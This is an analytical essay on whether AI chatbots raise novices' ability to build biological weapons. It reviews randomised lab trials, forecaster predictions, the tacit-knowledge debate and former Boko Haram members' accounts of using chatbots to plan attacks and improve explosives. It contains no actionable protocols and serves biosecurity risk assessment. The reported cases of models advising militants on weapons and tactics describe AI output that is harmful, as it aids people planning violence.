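In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site put 153 novices in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the result. None of the participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, but most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they lacked laboratory experience more than knowledge of biology.

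The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use it with leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone, including the internet-only group, first had four hours of training in how to use AI.

Participants worked alone in 39 sessions of four hours each. They had the necessary equipment and materials but no instructions, so they had to work out what to do themselves. They could try each task as often as they liked. The tasks used a harmless virus and were proxies for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

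The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the figures for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
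| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The P value for the main measure was 0.759. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this good for the AI group about three times in four.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a gap that chance would seldom produce (P = 0.025). But that comparison leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions, so it loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days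 sooner and with fewer attempts.

Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of assembling DNA. This is some evidence that AI helped, but it is weaker than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who fails early in a task also misses its later steps.

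In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If their model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). They also estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. The doubling that Amodei reported from Anthropic's own tests would fall within the interval and a tripling would not, although Anthropic was measuring something else.

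### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a success rate of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Four people in the AI group finished, compared with about 21 if the 27% forecast had been right.

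Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The virologists overestimated what novices could do without AI more than any other group did, perhaps because people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, and differences between such small groups are uncertain.

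After learning the results, most forecasters lowered their predictions for repeats of the trial. Their new median for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, both less than half of what they had first expected in 2025. They may have overcorrected, because they extrapolated from one noisy result and models have improved a great deal since then.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished all three core tasks, so the comparison depends heavily on luck. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. The confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

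Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. A trial of this size would have had a good chance of detecting such a difference. The tasks proved much harder than that, and the researchers later recalculated the power from the internet group's actual rate:

- If AI doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting it.
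- If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance was 73%.

Active Site's trial had a nearly two-in-three chance of missing a doubling of the odds. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require about 310 people in each group by the standard formula, four times as many as the trial had.

The trial is strong evidence against very large effects, since four completions would be unlikely if the true rate were anywhere near 27%. The trial also bears on Righetti's estimate of the risk from epidemics, which assumed that AI would enable another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a dangerous virus. An increase of ten percentage points would have been close to the upper end of the trial's confidence interval, so the models of mid-2025 probably did not have that effect on students in eight weeks. However, Righetti's assumption was about AI in general, and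 his hypothetical attackers could take longer.

The average may also not reflect AI's effect on the people who matter most. In the internet group, about 9 people produced the virus and 14 assembled the DNA. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, one or two people would have managed both. Five did, which suggests that a few able or persistent people tended to succeed at every task. An attacker who got that far would probably be such a person too. AI could affect that person differently from the typical student, and nine completions are too few to find out.

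### The smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of AI about one time in four.

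Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the two groups harder to compare. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three people in the internet group had succeeded, but the individual results they describe add up to two.

The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. In an early version, participants used a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The later model did not have this problem, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

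Anthropic ran an even smaller pilot in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures. It found no uplift, because the people without AI also did surprisingly well. AI has little room to help with a task that nearly everyone can already do, while Active Site's tasks were so hard that hardly anyone finished. A good trial needs tasks of intermediate difficulty, and researchers find it hard to predict which tasks those are.

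UK AISI gives a more positive account of its own unpublished laboratory studies. It says that novices with AI could succeed at hard tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It does not say how often people succeeded without AI, so these studies don't yet show how much AI improved their chances.

### Why did the gains on screen not carry over?

One possible reason is that people used the models badly. In Active Site's trial, some people hardly used AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. A more skilful user might have got better advice. However, Hong and colleagues found that heavy users were no more likely to grow cells successfully than light users, while AISI reports the opposite. Neither finding is conclusive, because people chose how much to use the models, and someone whose experiment is failing has more reason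 to ask for help.

The on-screen tests provide better evidence that poor use of the models matters. Zhang and colleagues' novices often scored well below the models they were using. These tests involved no laboratory work, so part of the gap between what the models can do and what novices achieve with them comes from how novices use them.

Physical skill is another possible explanation. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI also lost some confidence in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. But experts had expected growing cells to depend on physical skill more than any other task, and more than half of the internet group managed it. AI also seemed to help more with that task than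 with almost any other.

Participants may also have run out of time. The AI group was ahead at most of the intermediate steps, so more of its members might have finished with another month, which a real attacker could take. But the internet group would also have had the extra month, and a longer trial might have raised both success rates without changing the ratio between them.

A model can do very well on these tests and still be little use to a novice. Experts write the questions, using the right terminology and including the relevant facts. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts are relevant, so they may be unable to ask such a question.

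The best evidence about what went wrong appeared in November 2026. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, reviewed the conversations and notebooks from Active Site's trial. They looked closely at the DNA assembly task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces and method, which can be done entirely on a computer, before doing any work by hand.

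Of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 of them succeeded, so it looked as if most had failed for lack of practical skill. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had asked for both right and wrong pieces. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, leaving 29 who could have succeeded.

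- Counting from the 56 people, the success rate for the practical work was 12 ÷ 56 = 21%.
- Counting from the 29 people, it was 12 ÷ 29 = 41%.

The models had often given wrong advice, so at least some of the apparent clumsiness was really a mistake made on the computer. If all 60 people had received correct advice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The estimate is generous, because people who overcame bad advice were probably more able and might have had steadier hands. It also covers only one task. But it shows that better models could have produced a visible difference without anyone becoming more dexterous.

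Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. These improvements make two of the explanations, poor advice and poor use of the models, weaker reasons to expect the same result again. They have less effect on how long the work takes or on what people can learn only by doing it.

### Later models and later trials

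Active Site's participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and some newer ones became available during the trial. All of them are now well over a year old. The trial is good evidence about those models when used by students new to them, but it tells us little about the strongest models of December 2026. The later trials by Amazon and Reflection went only as far as written plans. In November 2026 Reflection was still in the early stages of its own laboratory trials.

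Luca Righetti, who helped lead the Active Site trial, explained for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, why such work falls behind. A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, including eight weeks in the laboratory. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year, separately from any release, and using them to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted.

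Righetti thinks people who can organise a trial like this are harder to find than the money to pay for it. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the costs he estimates for two leading sets of biology questions, about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. He adds that including another model is simple once the participants are there. That is true of the logistics, but comparing models means dividing the participants into smaller groups, and the groups were already too small.

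Righetti also wants researchers to start designing trials for teams of experts, though their success is harder to define when the work is new. Other fields need trials as well. For hacking, AISI commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, in which 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

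Righetti thinks that a trial like his may underestimate what happens outside the laboratory, because users get better with practice and other companies build tools that make a model more useful. The trial could also overestimate the danger, because Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and simplified some of the tasks. Its participants never had to combine their separate results into one project or hide what they were doing. An attacker would face all of these difficulties, so a success rate of 5% or 7% in this trial does not mean that one student in 15 or 20 could make a biological weapon.

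Because trials are slow, Righetti wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Good filters take months to develop, and using them early gives a company time to fix the ones that block legitimate science. If a trial then finds a problem with a model on the company's own servers, the company can tighten safeguards that already work. He warns that this approach does not work for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models.

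## Is practical skill still the barrier?

Active Site gave its novices a working laboratory and all the materials, and most of them still failed. Many scholars of biological weapons would have expected this, because they think a lack of practical skill, teamwork and organisation has done much more than a lack of information to keep terrorists from making weapons that could kill thousands. If they are right, a user might fail to make such a weapon even if a chatbot answered every question correctly.

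### What the weapons programmes found

The main source for this view is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University. She concludes that developing biological weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely produces what its backers hoped for, however much they spend. She studied the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. Only the American and Soviet programmes produced working weapons, and even those disappointed the armed forces.

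Much of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from former weapons scientists, whom she describes in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, from around the beginning of 2024. The American bioweapons programme recruited from leading universities, but its veterans told her that it took about two decades before they knew their agents well enough to use them as weapons. The Soviet Union staffed one new institute with excellent virologists, who still needed about five years to learn the work even though experienced weapons scientists were there to train them.

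*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a case in which written instructions were not enough to make a biological weapon. A Soviet institute sent detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the factory's staff could not make the weapon until some of its designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years, and the result still differed from the original.

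She explains these delays by tacit knowledge and describes several kinds of it. Individuals build up personal skills over years of practice, sometimes without realising it. Teams have communal knowledge that no single member fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations also hold knowledge in their habits and in how they divide the work.

In one example from physics, Soviet scientists during the Cold War reported such good measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western scientists suspected them of lying. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a Soviet scientist showed British colleagues that he greased the thread with oil from his own skin instead of animal grease. An adviser who knew this trick could have explained it in one sentence, but even after learning it, the British scientists needed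 about a year of practice to match the Soviet scientist's results.

Secrecy makes learning harder. Managers of a secret programme keep their staff apart, so someone with a problem may not know that a colleague has already solved it. They also tend to appoint people for loyalty instead of competence; South Africa, for example, put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. A lone attacker doesn't need to keep secrets from staff, but has no colleagues to learn from.

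The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, online by late 2024, applies this argument to chatbots. It says that acquiring the skill to handle living organisms is a greater barrier than obtaining materials, because organisms change and react unpredictably, and people learn to manage them only through long trial and error. It adds that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if the work were simple. Few have tried, however, which weakens that inference. The article also follows Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book closely, in places almost word for word, so it provides little independent support for her view.

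### What a military failure proves about terrorists

Four scholars reviewed the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). All of them admired it, and one, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, called the idea of a lone terrorist making such a weapon in his basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy". But he complained that the book lacks a clear definition of success. Armies want weapons that are precise, predictable and safe for their own troops, but someone who only wants to kill many people doesn't need all of that. For example, he thought an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town.

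Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that a lethal agent is not yet a weapon. She defines a programme as successful when it can deliver the agent in a way that causes mass casualties. Hymans still has a point, because a programme's failure to satisfy generals is weak evidence that a less demanding attacker would also fail. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases are also weaker evidence about contagious diseases than about weapons that have to be made in bulk.

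Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, wondered how the Soviet programme produced anything useful given its many problems. He thought those problems made it a poor test of whether genetic engineering could help create new weapons. If bad management ruined these programmes, their history is also weak evidence of how much AI would help a well-run one.

### The case that words can replace an apprenticeship

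Brent and McKelvey think that the emphasis on tacit knowledge is dangerous. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 31 December 2025), they argue that safety assessments based on tacit knowledge and inadequate tests "may create a false sense of security". People who believe that laboratory work can only be learned through an apprenticeship will not worry much about a model that gives good advice.

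One approach is to break tacit knowledge into separate abilities and ask whether a model can describe each of them. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, explains the reasoning. Knowledge is no longer tacit once someone has put it into words, so much of what looks like a barrier may be advice that nobody has bothered to write down.

Brent and McKelvey's historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb for his attack in 2011. He had no scientific training and taught himself from the internet. He worked alone from the first idea to the attack, choosing between alternatives, dealing with unexpected problems and keeping notes intended to instruct others. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than much of the laboratory biology that people worry about.

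Breivik's case is good evidence that a determined person can sometimes manage without a mentor or a team. But it is a single case, and people study it because he succeeded. Nobody knows how many others tried something similar and gave up. He also worked with chemicals, which are more stable than living organisms and don't evolve. And because he did it without AI, his case doesn't show how much a model adds to self-teaching.

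Brent and McKelvey asked three models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because nobody followed the guidance in a laboratory. Active Site's novices did follow advice from newer models, on a different task, and some of the advice was wrong.

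Exams provide some further support. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1 model scored about 87% on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of knowledge relevant to such weapons, while human experts scored 60%. That test is mostly about theory, but the article argues that another exam, the Virology Capabilities Test, appears to answer doubts about whether such knowledge is practical. The virology test does show that models can put a good deal of practical knowledge into words, but the dispute is about whether a reader can then do the work.

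Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* replies to this line of argument, though it doesn't name Brent and McKelvey. She objects that analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that someone could write down, and so leave out unconscious skill and what only a team knows. She makes three further points:

- A user without the relevant skills cannot tell whether a model's advice is right.
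- Even correct instructions need adapting to local conditions, such as the equipment and the water.
- Most assessments look only at the early stage of designing an agent and ignore the many stages that follow.

The point about bad advice weakens as models improve, because users have less need to check advice that is nearly always right. A model given the user's results might also help with local conditions, which is the kind of extended help that Amodei fears. The point about later stages is harder to answer, because even perfect instruction in one technique may do little for the rest of the project.

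People who have worked in laboratories also disagree. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly. A reader with laboratory experience replied that this was slightly exaggerated, and that basic coordination and a first-year student's understanding are enough for most of the tasks she described. Both could be right if most steps are easy and a few are very hard.

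Experts' intuitions about how easy it is to make a weapon can be unreliable. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. After she asked him to talk through each stage, he decided it wasn't so simple. American weapons veterans changed their minds in the same way. Her questions may have led them to that answer, but the virologists who forecast Active Site's results also overestimated what novices could do.

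Understating or overstating how easily people can make biological weapons can do harm. Brent and McKelvey fear that false comfort will leave dangerous models without proper safeguards. But al-Qaeda's deputy leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had become interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

### How much the weakest step matters

If a project has five independent steps and a person must succeed at all of them, the chance of overall success is the five separate chances multiplied together.

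| Situation | Chance of success at each step | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 3.1% |
| AI helps with two steps | 80%, 80%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 8% |
| No help, and one step is very hard | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 1% | 0.06% |
| AI helps with two steps but not with the very hard one | 80%, 80%, 50%, 50%, 1% | 0.16% |

As sceptics argue, one very hard step keeps the overall chance of success low, here below 0.2% even with AI. But AI makes success 2.56 times as likely (1.6 × 1.6) with or without that step.

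Help with the hard step would matter far more. Raising its chance of success from 1% to 50% would make overall success 50 times as likely. So tacit knowledge matters most if it makes some step so hard that AI can't do much about it.

This simple model leaves out repeated attempts. If someone could try the step with a 1% chance of success 100 times, and each try were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With AI's help on two other steps, his overall chance would then be about 10% instead of 0.16%. If there were also a 1% risk before each try that the police would stop him, his chance of completing that step would fall from 63% to about 43%.

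Real attempts are not independent, however. A person who doesn't understand his mistake may repeat it 100 times, while one who learns from each failure will do better than calculated. Each failure can also waste weeks or months of work. In an interview with Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says scientists persevere partly because they have seen somebody else succeed and know the result is possible. An untrained person working alone lacks that assurance, though a model might give him some of it.

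The steps may depend on one another too. If half of all people could do every step and the other half could do none, the chance of success at each step would still be 50%, but the overall chance would be 50% instead of 3%. There was some sign of this in Active Site's results, where the same few people tended to succeed at several tasks. Dependence can also make success less likely, because an early mistake may ruin a later step, and parts that work separately may not work together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls fitting everything together "integration" and considers it one of the main obstacles.

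Some steps are also outside the attacker's control. Righetti's model of bioterrorism assumes that only about one in five attacks with a virus would grow into an epidemic, with or without AI. But an attacker may find a route that avoids the hardest step, or pay someone else to do that step.

### Could machines or contractors supply the skill?

People have predicted since the 1980s that new technology would make biological weapons easy for untrained people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks they have made the same mistake each time by assuming that a tool works by itself. George Mason University (2024) summarises her view as being that new tools create new problems, which take new expertise to solve. She gives the example of Libya, which bought uranium enrichment equipment on the black market. Inspectors later found it still in its crates because nobody there knew how to use it.

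AI design tools have a similar limitation. Researchers at an American drug company reversed the purpose of their AI system to see whether it would propose toxic molecules. In under six hours it listed 40,000 that might serve as chemical weapons, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. The company did not make any of them. The list doesn't show that the molecules are stable or that anyone could produce them. Very few of the promising candidates that drug companies identify become drugs.

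Sundaram reports in *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* that the US National Academies reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. They found AI most useful for design and said that better design tools would not necessarily make the designs easier to produce physically. They also thought that designing a new virus was beyond the tools of the time. That judgement now looks outdated, given the AI-designed viruses from Stanford, though making those took trained scientists and a specialised laboratory. Righetti and colleagues warn that as coding agents improve, they could help people modify or build harmful biological AI tools. Someone using those tools would still need to have the physical work done.

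Automation could reduce that work. Sundaram notes that biologists are trying hard to standardise and automate their experiments, for good reasons such as safety and reproducibility, and that this may erode the old barriers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, defended testing what models know partly because automation and outsourcing might remove the other obstacles, leaving knowledge as the main one.

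Existing automated laboratories don't yet supply the practical skill a novice lacks. Olvera explains that experts have to adjust them for each new kind of experiment, so the person who sets up the machine needs the skill instead of the person at the bench. Still, even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected that AI-guided general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually pass on expertise in ways that are impossible today. In *AI and bio-threat assessments*, Vogel mentions that some people worry about automated laboratories that customers control over the internet. But Vogel, who has long studied the role of tacit knowledge in weapons programmes, considers AI-assisted biological weapons a distant possibility.

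Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more doubtful about machines. When her interviewer suggested an assistant that could judge by sight whether cells in a dish were healthy, she said she didn't think a machine could really capture that kind of judgement, and that a human would always have to be involved somewhere. She would worry more about a technology that made living agents behave predictably. Her doubt about the assistant looks less well founded now than in early 2024, because ordinary chatbots can examine photographs of experiments, but nobody has yet shown that their judgement can replace an experienced scientist's.

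An attacker could also hire a contractor to do the hard step, but the contractor can refuse. Olvera argues that no legitimate laboratory would carry out the most dangerous parts of the work. She assumes that governments will regulate automated laboratories properly, and admits that the rules aren't in place yet. If a contractor would succeed at the hard step 90% of the time but turned away nine in ten dangerous customers, such a customer's chance at that step would be 9%, compared with 1% alone. The overall chance in the last row of the table would rise from 0.16% to 1.4%. To be effective, screening would therefore have to stop far more than nine in ten, or lead to arrests often enough to deter people.

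In the near future, automation may help trained people most, since they can set up the machines. The Combating Terrorism Center article says amateurs can do far more biology than they used to but still lack the tacit knowledge to pose a serious threat. It describes knowledgeable insiders, irresponsible experimenters and state-backed groups as greater concerns.

### Tests that could settle the dispute

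Each side has proposed ways to get better evidence. Brent and McKelvey want tests that cover every ability a real project requires, instead of scattered questions about biology. These tests would show which parts of the work a model can and can't explain. But even if a model explained everything well, that would not persuade a sceptic who doubts that explanations are enough.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to watch scientists use AI in real experiments and record what goes wrong and how the scientists fix it. For any new tool, she would ask which stage of the work it speeds up, whether the benefit reaches later stages, and what new problems and skills it brings. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly called for studies of the link between getting information from a model and causing real harm. Observing scientists would be a good way to learn about experts, but not about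 people who teach themselves.

In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) call for threat assessments that go beyond showing that something is possible and make more use of the historical record. They point to a University of Maryland database on violent groups and unconventional weapons, which lost its US government funding in 2024. Its team still collects data but can no longer maintain the database, and Arnold and Mauroni suggest that AI companies could pay for it. The database would help show where past attackers failed, although most of them had no AI.

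Righetti turns the assumptions behind his epidemic estimates into a more precise threshold. A randomised trial would have to find the extra 10% of graduates able to do the laboratory work, and an expert panel would have to judge that AI could help produce satisfactory plans for an attack. These tests assess laboratory work and planning separately, so they could miss the difficulty of combining them.

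A fairer test of the disagreement would give novices a long, harmless project whose parts have to work together. One group would have only written sources, another would also have AI, and a third would have an experienced teacher. The group with AI should do nearly as well as the group with a teacher if Brent and McKelvey are right, and fall well behind if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, especially when putting the parts together.

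## What violent groups and criminals have done with AI

Terrorists and criminals already use AI. The evidence comes from interviews with former members of violent groups, lists of publicly known cases, and reports by the companies whose models the offenders used. None of these sources has a comparison group, so they are much better evidence of what people did with AI than of how much it helped.

### Boko Haram's AI teams

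The most detailed evidence about a terrorist group comes from Antonia Juelich, who held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published her study on 10 July 2026, and HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises it at length. The interviewees came from both main factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which sides with Islamic State, and its rival JAS.

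Earlier evidence came mostly from material jihadists left in online forums and Telegram groups, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Because groups publish their propaganda but hide their bomb-making, researchers who looked online were likely to conclude that terrorists used AI mainly for propaganda. Juelich could ask about the hidden uses because she had worked on the conflict for almost a decade and had built up trust.

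Former Boko Haram members told Juelich they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Before attacks, they used the chatbots to plan, identify captured weapons and improve explosives. They also asked for tactical advice during operations, and afterwards tried to work out what had gone wrong. Much of this was everyday problem-solving. Juelich's description of AI as an "operational assistant" in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) fits the CSIS forecast of gradual gains in efficiency.

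Both factions set up AI teams, which had 5 to 20 members according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The teams questioned the models, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed the accounts and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves and had to pass their questions up. HSToday points out that this arrangement makes the group's ability more durable because it doesn't depend on any one member's knowledge.

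Boko Haram members learned much of their initial skill with chatbots from people abroad. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) relays a former commander's account of a workshop in 2023 or 2024, where dozens of members sat around a big screen while outsiders taught them to use chatbots. The trainers probably belonged to the Islamic State network. ISWAP members described repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025, and JAS members said they had learned from different jihadist contacts.

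Juelich thinks that knowledge of AI is spreading between armed groups through the same channels they have long used to share weapons skills and drone knowledge. She infers that similar training has probably reached other branches of Islamic State. This is reasonable, given how closely the branches cooperate, but her interviews covered only Nigeria.

The group's use of AI remained conventional, although some former members expressed openness to mass-casualty weapons. Mauroni had challenged readers to name one existing terrorist group that wants an AI-designed pathogen. A few people's openness doesn't meet that challenge, since al-Qaeda's leaders badly wanted mass-casualty weapons and still failed to get them. But it is some evidence that people willing to consider mass killing also exist inside an organisation with money, discipline and an AI team.

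### How far to trust the interviews

Ingram, who led the US State Department's Office of Countering Violent Extremism, points out in *The handler was the app* that the study consists of testimony, with no server logs or forensic evidence. Ingram adds that it does not prove the fighters became more lethal.

Juelich's interviewees may have misremembered some details. Most of the use she documented took place in 2023 and 2024, and only one interviewee could speak about 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Reports differ on when she held the interviews. The Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026, while Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024. If the later dates are right, some interviewees were describing conversations from two or three years earlier. They would probably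 remember that a team had asked a chatbot about explosives, but might not remember how much of the final design came from the chatbot rather than the bomb-maker.

The 27 people are also an unusual sample. ADF Magazine says they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who were well placed to know about the AI teams but may have had reasons to praise those teams. People may overrate special training they received, and former members of a violent group may prefer to credit AI for the group's deadlier bombs.

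Other details make the main findings more credible. Members of two rival factions, with different trainers, told similar stories. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. The AI teams therefore quite likely existed and asked about weapons and attacks. It is far less certain how much better the group fought as a result.

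The details of such cases are hard to check, as one episode shows. After trenches stopped an ISWAP motorcycle attack on a Nigerian military base, ISWAP commanders who had seen a film in which motorcycles jumped over bridges asked a chatbot how to do something similar. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) records that 18 fighters reportedly died in training and eight mastered the jump, and that the group then reportedly attacked again and crossed the trenches.

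The database's editors had to infer the date of the second attack by matching it to a Nigerian news report from November 2024. The report describes an assault on the town of Kukawa in which fighters on motorcycles crossed trenches, and it doesn't mention AI. Its URL refers to a "decisive defeat" of Boko Haram, but Ingram writes that the fighters "took the base". Either the editors matched the story to the wrong battle or the tactic worked less well than the story suggests.

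Even if every detail is true, it is uncertain how much the chatbot contributed. The idea came from a film, and the riders learned the jump by practising it. A former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but the group lost 18 men to trial and error despite having the AI's advice.

### The missing counterfactual

Juelich's study doesn't measure what Boko Haram would have done without AI, so it can't show how much AI helped the group. Nor does it claim that AI enabled any attack the group couldn't have carried out otherwise. Former members did describe practical gains, including more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. One said the group had sent 200 fighters into a battle and lost 60, and then learned with AI's help that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. But the group might have learned this from its losses without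 AI.

When the group got AI, the foreign trainers also brought laptops and continuing support, and the group was adapting drones for combat. Suppose that 30% of a group's attacks succeeded before it had AI and 45% did afterwards. Comparing the two figures wouldn't show how much of the increase came from AI and how much from the other changes.

- If better training and drones alone would have raised the rate to 40%, AI added 5 percentage points.
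- If the army had meanwhile improved its defences, so that the rate would otherwise have fallen to 20%, AI added 25 points.

An observer would see the same rise of 15 points in both cases.

According to a passage from Juelich's report quoted by ASIS International, several improvements reinforced one another and together allowed complex operations, such as drone attacks on several sites at once, that would be "impossible with any single enhancement alone". This is consistent with the study's modest position on what AI made possible, because an operation may depend on better recruits, intelligence and equipment together, while AI is only one of several ways to get each.

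Juelich told AFP, in an article carried by eNCA, that the jihadists already had the internet and experienced commanders, but that chatbots gave them step-by-step instructions and let them ask specific questions. Amodei fears this kind of patient technical support. Active Site's novices had it too, but they finished their laboratory work no more often than people without it.

Unlike those novices, the fighters could draw on practical experience. The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that the groups staffed their AI teams with bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. A bomb-maker can recognise a bad answer and already has the manual skill to use a good one. If AI mainly helps people with such experience, the findings from Juelich's interviews and Active Site's trial could both be right.

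Better evidence probably exists, but different organisations hold it. Rebecca Hersman, who has criticised AI companies for fixating on the lone terrorist with a virus, told the Washington Examiner that companies may see suspicious behaviour, intelligence agencies may have secret reports, and researchers may have interviews. She proposes a centre where government officials and company representatives with security clearance could combine this evidence. Analysts there might confirm a fighter's account of a conversation. To learn whether the conversation mattered, they would still need to compare cases, perhaps units that received AI training early with similar units that received it later.

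Even a small effect would matter in a conflict of this size. ASIS International gives a total of about 43,000 deaths, an average of about 2,500 a year over the 17 years since the insurgency began in 2009. If AI made the conflict 3% deadlier, about 75 more people would die each year, and nobody could distinguish that increase from normal year-to-year variation.

### Seventy deaths "linked to" AI

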